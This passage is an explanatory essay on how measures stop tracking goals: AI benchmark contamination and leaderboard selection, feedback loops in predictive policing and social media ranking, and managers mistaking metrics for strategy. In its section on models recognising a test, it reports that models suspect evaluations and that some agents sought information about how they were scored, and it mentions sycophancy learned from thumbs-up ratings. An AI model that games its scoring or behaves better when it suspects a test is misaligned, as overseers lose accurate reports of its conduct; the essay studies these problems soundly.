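Coverage is another problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance, and that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. A pass rate ignores how severe each failure is and how often the situation comes up. Yu and colleagues show why frequency matters with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a large sample of real conversations,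 so by this estimate the model would comply with a hateful request about six times as often as with one about self-harm.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*. It can happen without anyone cheating, and it particularly affects coding tests because programmers post so much of their work online.

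SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to repair the code. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. Some of the original tests were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

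In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

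In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a detail that the solver had no reason to choose. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

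The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only slightly above the best published result. Above that score, a model would gain more from knowing the expected answers than from programming better.

Some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that a later version of the software had introduced and that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model could reproduce parts of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

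OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but it reported contamination in its own model as well. The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, so a score can look stable while it becomes less informative. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. Some of that benchmark's questions are also public, so its scores may become less informative in the same way.

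Keeping the questions secret helps, but outsiders must then trust whoever has access to them. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, but neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI had announced its o3 model. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but nobody outside the two organisations could check.

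Companies can also fit a model to a benchmark without copying any of its questions, for instance by training on exercises that closely resemble the test. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the others, so over the years the methods become adapted to the benchmark.

### Publishing the best of 27

Answers should be harder to memorise when a leaderboard gets new questions every day. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs and which opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

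*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model on LMArena, see how each scored, and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private entries from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from university laboratories. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

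This kind of selection produces a winner's curse. To measure it, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. Roughly, then, choosing the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 adds about 20.

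This advantage fades as visitors cast new votes on the published model. LMArena itself estimates the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

Variants that differ can give a larger gain. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, though the simulation doesn't estimate what Meta gained. It reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

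When the variants differ, part of the winner's lead is real because voters prefer that variant, and fresh votes won't remove that part. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this is a problem. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if pre-release testing helps developers suit their models to what millions of people prefer. This is a good defence if the goal is to please the site's voters, but it is less convincing if readers use the ranking to choose the best model for their work, or if one company tests 27 variants and a competitor tests one.

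Companies also receive the requests that visitors send to their models. Of the December 2024 requests that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. To see how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data beat a comparison model on 23.5% of a set of Arena-style questions, while the version whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training improved performance on Arena questions but not in general. LMArena notes that an AI judge scored these contests on 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

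Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena has since said that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. This addresses the risk that a variant was chosen because of a lucky score. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and limit the number of variants, which would also let readers see how much selection lay behind a result.

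### Pleasing the voters

Llama 4 also shows how a company can adapt a model to voters' tastes. When Meta released the family in April 2025, an "experimental" version of its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. People who then tried the public version found its answers plainer. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers, often full of emojis. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

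LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) points out that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places exaggerates the gap between the two versions. Still, people who chose Llama 4 because it ranked second got a different model from the one that had earned that rank.

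Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed that the problem went beyond one leaderboard. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but no single model achieved all of them.

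Voters' tastes can distort a leaderboard's ranking even when nobody cheats. A voter who asks about a medicine may not know whether the answer is right, but can see at once that it is friendly and well laid out. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-4o's flattery have the same weakness.

Branford and Kraft argue that the problem is structural, because a good score brings a company customers, prestige and trust, which encourages practices that each look defensible but can together make the scores misleading. Their claim that many prominent benchmarks do little except mislead and exclude the public goes too far, because models have gained real abilities over the same period. People can test how much of a particular rise in scores is real.

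### Checking a score against a second test

Education researchers have for decades checked whether gains on one test carry over to another. In a 1991 study, Daniel Koretz and colleagues examined an American school district that pressured schools to raise test scores. When the district replaced its mathematics test with a new one, the average third-grade score fell by about half a school year, then returned to its earlier level over the next few years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers had stopped preparing them for. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils who had prepared for it. Pupils had learned whichever test was in use, and much of that learning did not carry over to another test of the same subject.

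The abandoned test served here as an audit measure. Koretz later compared scores on Kentucky's state test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no consequences for schools. Gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test. Such comparisons should use changes in scores rather than levels, because pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't matter. If they always do, their scores will be lower every year, but the gain will be unaffected.

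Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a similar check in 2019. Machine-learning researchers had been using the same ImageNet test photographs for years, and many suspected that their models had adapted to those particular pictures. Recht's team built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old test generally came with improvements at least as large on the new one.

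If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, the latest models' scores should have dropped the most, but they didn't. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. A later reanalysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop in scores to a statistical bias in how the new pictures were selected. A measure used to audit another can also be biased, so a drop in the average score doesn't prove that the earlier scores were inflated.

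The ImageNet result is reassuring about rankings because nearly all the models lost a similar amount. Language models may differ more in how much they lose. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas today each company collects its own data, and some will have included more of the test than others. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that scores fall significantly on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely reason. An evaluator who finds such a fall should check whether some models lose much more than others, since that would change which one to choose.

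### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts many of these criticisms. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has written a book about how benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

Benchmarks let developers train a model however they like but require everyone to test on the same data. Researchers who disagree about theory, and have no reason to trust each other, can therefore find out whose method works better. The results have sometimes been unwelcome. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which sophisticated speech recognition systems did no better than statistical methods that people considered dumb. In 2012, a neural network beat every other kind of program on ImageNet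 by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction.

Hardt bases much of the defence on rankings. Accuracy figures from the ImageNet era did not carry over to new images, but the ranking of the models did. This supports using benchmarks to compare methods and decide which ideas to build on, but not to treat a score as a level of ability, compare models with people, or decide that a model is ready for a hospital. That last decision depends on whether better scores lead to better outcomes there.

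Even rankings are harder to defend for language models, because a model may rank higher only because its developer trained it on more tasks like those in the test. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner proposed giving every model the same extra training on such tasks before testing it. When they did this with models released up to 2024, newer models largely lost their advantage on two popular benchmarks over older models trained with similar computing power. The method suggests that contamination doesn't have to ruin comparisons, though outsiders can't easily apply it to commercial models whose parameters are secret.

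A shared test also affects what people work on. If every company competes on programming, models will improve fastest at programming, whether or not that is what most people need. A benchmark that is no longer useful is hard to replace. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more about how to raise scores than about how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

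### Models that recognise a test

An audit measure is useful only if a system behaves in the audit as it does in ordinary use. Some recent models suspect that they are being tested, which the image classifiers of 2019 could not do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that during an evaluation that July, OpenAI's agents had sought information about how they were scored.

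A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its scores will be too high on both the benchmark and the audit measure, and comparing the two won't reveal the problem. Evaluators would then have to look at what the model does in ordinary use, which is harder to score and often private.

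## When acting on a measure changes what it describes

People may change when somebody acts on a prediction about them, whereas the questions in a benchmark stay the same whatever a model answers. For example, a bank charges more interest to a customer it expects to default, and a video site shows more cookery to a viewer it expects to like it. Acting on a measure can go wrong by changing something that merely accompanies the goal, without bringing the goal any closer, or by changing the data that developers use to train the next model.

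### Raising something that only accompanies the goal

Suppose a video site finds that people who write comments tend to stay members for years. It starts prompting everyone to comment, and the number of comments doubles. If people had been commenting because they already liked the site, the prompts won't make members stay any longer. This is the causal mechanism on Manheim and Garrabrant's list.

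Real platforms face this problem when they choose how to rank posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A typical feed scores each post with a weighted sum of the predicted chances that a user will click, like, comment and so on. Companies want the weights that keep the most users coming back over the long run. Estimates of these weights from usage records are precise but biased, because people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the records don't show. Experiments avoid the bias, but they must be so large and long that a company can test only a few combinations of weights.

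Models can learn the same mistake through reinforcement learning. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) tested two standard methods on a simple problem of this kind. The "off-policy" method, which learned from behaviour other than its current strategy, was misled by the correlation, but the "on-policy" method, which learned from the results of its current strategy, was not. One simple example doesn't show that on-policy learning is safe in general.

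### Predictions that alter their own data

A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate. If that rate makes the loan harder to repay, the prediction makes default more likely, and the bank's records will then support it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. The paper instead uses a distribution that depends on the model in use, written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters.

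The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on D(θ), the data that appear once people act on its predictions. (Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by its squared error.) A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that appear once people act on this model's predictions. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model, so its owners see no sign that a better one exists.

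A version of the paper's coin-tossing example with round numbers shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. An event has a 70% chance of happening if the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point above 50% in the prediction adds 0.2 points to that chance. A model that predicts 75% is stable, because the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%. The event then happens only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the outcome more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. If the event is a loan default, the optimal model scores better by causing more defaults.

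Applicants can also respond to the model. In the paper's simulations with credit data, they lower their predicted risk by changing features that correlate with repayment, such as their number of credit lines, without becoming any more likely to repay. The altered applications then become training data for the next model.

### Where retraining ends up

When a model's accuracy slips, developers usually retrain it on recent data. In a hypothetical example, a district has 10 incidents a week, and residents report all of them. The police send more patrols where a model predicts more incidents. For every two predicted incidents, the patrols add one record, on average, by writing up minor matters that would otherwise go unrecorded.

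The first model is trained on records made before the patrols began and predicts 10. The patrols add 5 records, so the next model is trained on 15. Its prediction leads to 17.5 records, the next to 18.75, and so on towards 20. At 20, the patrols add 10 records to the original 10, so the model's prediction matches its data perfectly but is twice as high as it should be.

This model is stable, and because its error is zero, it is also performatively optimal. Further searching for an optimal model would not help. Stability and performative optimality both depend on how well predictions match the records, and here the records have diverged from the goal.

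The predictions settle because each additional predicted incident adds less than one record. With 0.9 records per predicted incident they would settle at 100, and with 1 or more they would grow for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the patrol example, with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is one half, so the distance halves each time.

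If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A traffic app might predict a jam on a road, so every driver takes another route and the road stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, every driver comes back, and the road jams.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that using data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one makes retraining converge faster and in more cases, but this doesn't ensure that the resulting model is good.

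### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Police forces have used software with a similar loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes PredPol, which Los Angeles and other US cities were using at the time. Its formula treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area. Officers go to the areas with the highest predictions, and whatever they discover there goes back into the data. PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which is not quite the same as where crime will happen.

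In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of the policing software PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. They began with past police records and compared the predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. As patrols added the drug crimes they found to the records, the predictions diverged substantially from the estimate, and the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

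Ensign and colleagues explain the feedback loop with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for districts A and B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random to determine where the only officer goes, then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting records, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. When a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets almost all the patrols, although its share would be 52% if they were divided in proportion to crime.

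Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. The table shows the paper's formula applied to these two districts.

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols for B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the worst outcome, so the loop should be most dangerous for offences that people seldom report, such as drug use. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data before they reach the software, so that it can learn the true rates. A cruder correction would count discoveries per hour of patrol.

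Both studies use simulations and mathematics, not arrest data from a city that used the software. The urn model assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they do, recorded crime might fall where the police go, which would undermine the prediction instead of confirming it. However, the model's assumption that officers and residents in both districts record crime at its true rate is generous.

### What ranking by engagement selects

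Social media feeds are the largest deployed case. Most big platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, the chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Like the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery, these actions reflect a reaction in the moment. The feed also determines what people can click on, and their clicks then train the next version.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the algorithm of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

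The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also said the algorithm's selection left them feeling worse about the other side. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4, rather than users, labelled the tweets.

The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological feed for political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. However, the audit captured the feeds at a single moment, and reactions to individual tweets may not last.

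### Experiments on live feeds

Newer experiments changed what people saw for days or months. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment on X with 1,256 users before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards a party's supporters, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed for a week.

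People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group. People who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each change equalled about three years of the long-term American trend. They found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though they could have missed a small effect.

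*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months. Some moved constructive posts up, one added reliable news, and others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes of them. Together they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly, so chance is a more serious worry than in a study with one outcome. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes this finding more credible.

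Average active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise is surprising if X's own ranking was already the best at holding people's attention. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The experiment covered only desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones.

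*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a feedback loop. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and neither switch measurably changed hostility between the parties.

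This seems to be because people exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept following them. By the end, their *chronological* feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The figure is uncertain because only 599 participants supplied their feeds at that stage, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways nobody measured. But the result suggests that the accounts someone follows partly reflect what the algorithm showed them earlier, not just their own preferences. It also complicates Milli and colleagues' audit, as they acknowledge, because the algorithm had already partly shaped their chronological baseline.

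### The platforms' case for engagement

Platforms have good evidence that people use engagement-ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several companies also told the workshop that users with chronological feeds were less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years.

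Chronological feeds are not always more reliable, either. In the 2020 experiment, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual ranking also used measures of quality. In a Lawfare article, industry veterans dispute that companies optimise for engagement alone. They say that recommender systems combine many signals and that a company has to look after the health of its platform to last.

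Returning to a site is better evidence of value than a click because it takes a deliberate choice, but it is still a proxy, since people also return out of habit. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which can mislead them even about retention. When Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' ranking, those users' activity was up after a month but down after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

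### Surveys and other signals

The most direct alternative is to ask people about individual posts. Hardly anyone answers surveys often, so platforms train models to predict the answers. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. But one platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated only weakly with people's real answers, at about 0.2. Wording matters too, since asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry.

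Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a recent example. The company asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests. A model predicts these answers, and Meta now uses the predictions in its ranking. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

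These results suggest that engagement data did not capture something people noticed. However, Meta trained the model on the same kind of survey it used to judge the results, so the ratings are a target rather than an audit measure. Content that matches someone's interests may also do little for their sleep or knowledge.

Giving people what they say they want can also harm others. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so it may be a poor guide to a full-scale feed.

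Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of higher quality. But in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, ranking posts by predicted approval from both parties had no statistically significant effect on polarization, and it reduced time on X. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down worked better and did not significantly worsen people's experience.

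### Why a fixed dataset misses these effects

Developers usually test a new model on stored data that it has not seen. Those data come from D(θ) for the old model, but the test should measure how well the new model does on the data that will appear once it is in use. Holding back more of the old data makes the test result more precise but does not correct for this difference.

In the patrol example, a model that predicts 10 is exactly right on records from before the patrols and off by 10 on records from the end. A model that predicts 20 has the opposite results. Neither set of records shows that the predictions caused the change. Similarly, a social media log contains no reactions to posts that the feed never showed, and no posts that people would have written under a different ranking.

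Data collected over time can help. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks in such data for signs that a model's own predictions are causing the drift. Comparing groups of users who see different rankings gives stronger evidence, but it can miss changes in what people post. If a platform changes the feed for 1% of its users, politicians and journalists have little reason to post differently, though they might write quite differently if everyone's feed changed. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, ideally chosen at random.

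## How people come to treat the measure as the goal

People who use a measure can stop noticing that it differs from the goal, a mistake called *surrogation*. For example, a manager responsible for satisfied customers may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself, and reject a change that customers would like because it wouldn't raise the score. This can happen even to people who gain nothing from a high score. But most engineers who rank posts by predicted clicks know that a click is only a stand-in for what users value, and some run surveys to check.

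### How surrogation differs from gaming

Someone who games a measure knows that it isn't the goal, whereas someone who surrogates has lost sight of that. The American bank Wells Fargo probably had both problems. It wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They were gaming the measure, since they can hardly have believed that a fake account was a relationship. But Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in a 2019 article that the bank's management had surrogated by letting the cross-selling figure replace the strategy.

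Gaming and surrogation need different remedies. People who game a measure already know it is flawed, so reminding them is useless, but they will probably stop once gaming it no longer earns them a reward. A manager who has come to treat the measure as the goal may keep pursuing it after the bonus is gone, but a reminder that it is flawed might help.

Researchers don't always distinguish gaming a measure from surrogation, which is sincerely mistaking the measure for the goal. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, gives the example of university teachers who raise students' grades late in the semester to get better evaluations. Those teachers are gaming the evaluations, whereas a teacher who had surrogated would sincerely conclude from high ratings that the teaching was good.

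### The accounting experiments

The term *surrogation* comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), which explains it by *attribute substitution*, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, managers who ask whether their strategy is working may instead answer whether the score has gone up.

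Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate, or treat a measure as the strategy itself, more when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. One possible reason is that a manager who sees three measures of customer satisfaction that sometimes conflict is less likely to think that any of them *is* customer satisfaction.

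The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the financial incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure cost participants money. People who are paid for a score will pursue it whatever they believe about it, but self-interest can't explain why participants pursued it under these two conditions.

A follow-up paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), examined whether managers surrogate less when they help set the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less, but to the researchers' surprise, deliberating about it had no such effect. Consulting managers and then deciding without them therefore probably gives a company little protection against surrogation.

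Akinyele's later experiment reached a similar result about pay, but it is weaker evidence. Eighty people recruited online played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine ways to cut costs. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but larger savings meant lower quality. Half the participants received a fixed bonus of $5 and the other half 20% of the savings, converted from an imaginary currency. On the scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid about saving money and the other half that it was flexible, which made no significant difference.

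Akinyele counts a higher choice as more surrogation, but a participant who understood that dirtier water is worse and wanted a bigger bonus would have made the same choice. The experiment shows that the bonus changed behaviour, but not that it changed anyone's idea of the goal. Separating the two would have required a second round without the bonus. The city was also imaginary, which made its residents easy to neglect.

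Other experiments help explain how surrogation starts. Paul Black and colleagues found that it can happen when managers merely receive a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. Jeremiah Bentley found that gaming can turn into surrogation. People whose pay depended on a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that the measure influenced the outcome. Bentley argues that people adjust their beliefs because they dislike acting against them. The effect was larger in people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits this explanation. Letting participants explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation.

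There is also some evidence from brain scans. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared people's brain activity as they read phrases about measures and phrases about strategies. Activity for the measure phrases was more like that for concrete words, and activity for the strategy phrases was more like that for abstract words. This may be why measures come to mind so easily, but that alone doesn't make people confuse a measure with a strategy, just as a person can find "thermometer" easier to picture than "heat" without confusing the two.

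Some executives want their staff to surrogate. Jeff Reinking and colleagues interviewed 27 managers and found that senior ones designed dashboards so that people lower down would treat the numbers as the strategy. This can be reasonable. A warehouse worker who thinks only about the share of parcels that leave on time may serve customers well, provided someone else still checks whether that share is the right goal. The arrangement becomes dangerous if the people who designed the dashboard also start to treat its numbers as the strategy.

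### Value capture and what is wrong with it

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in *Value Capture* (2024). People often have values that are rich and hard to put into words, such as caring about their health. Then they encounter someone else's simplified version, usually a number, and start basing their decisions on that instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and a year later be walking on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps. Unlike surrogation, which is a mistake about what a number represents, value capture changes what a person wants.

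Nguyen thinks adopting a simplified metric as one's own value does harm in two ways. The metric tends to leave out much of what made the activity worthwhile. Adopting it also reduces people's autonomy, because people normally refine their values through experience, and someone who takes on a ready-made metric leaves that work to whoever designed it. Institutions usually design metrics to compare large numbers of people and combine their results, and have no reason to make them suit any one person's life.

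In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but objects that it isn't clear what. Every proxy leaves out part of what people value, so calling a proxy a distortion only repeats that it is a proxy. Proxies are also useful for making decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and calls these cases *proxy failure*.

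Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective can lower people's utility without limit. Neth finds the theorem's main condition too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, and too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

One of Neth's examples shows what matters instead. Suppose a good world needs happiness (x) and beauty (y), and its value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit the two so that

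2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best achievable world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, so it is worth about 6.64. A planner who can measure only happiness will end up with 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is worth 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight improvement if it started with 2 of each, worth 4. The proxy leads to the same final state in both cases, so whether it did harm depends on how good the world was before.

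Neth defines a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some quality that the proxy leaves out is now above its minimum, and every feasible world in which that quality fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. For example, a university department that starts to maximise its number of publications meets the condition if its papers now have some significance and publishing only trivial papers would be worse, however many there were. Given Actual Balance, maximising the proxy completely is worse than doing nothing. The result doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and a modest increase in the proxy might still help.

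Neth offers this argument as a "decision-theoretic vindication" of the idea that value capture is bad. It improves on Nguyen's account by identifying which proxies do damage. It also allows for harmless cases, such as someone who becomes obsessed with their step count and ends up much healthier.

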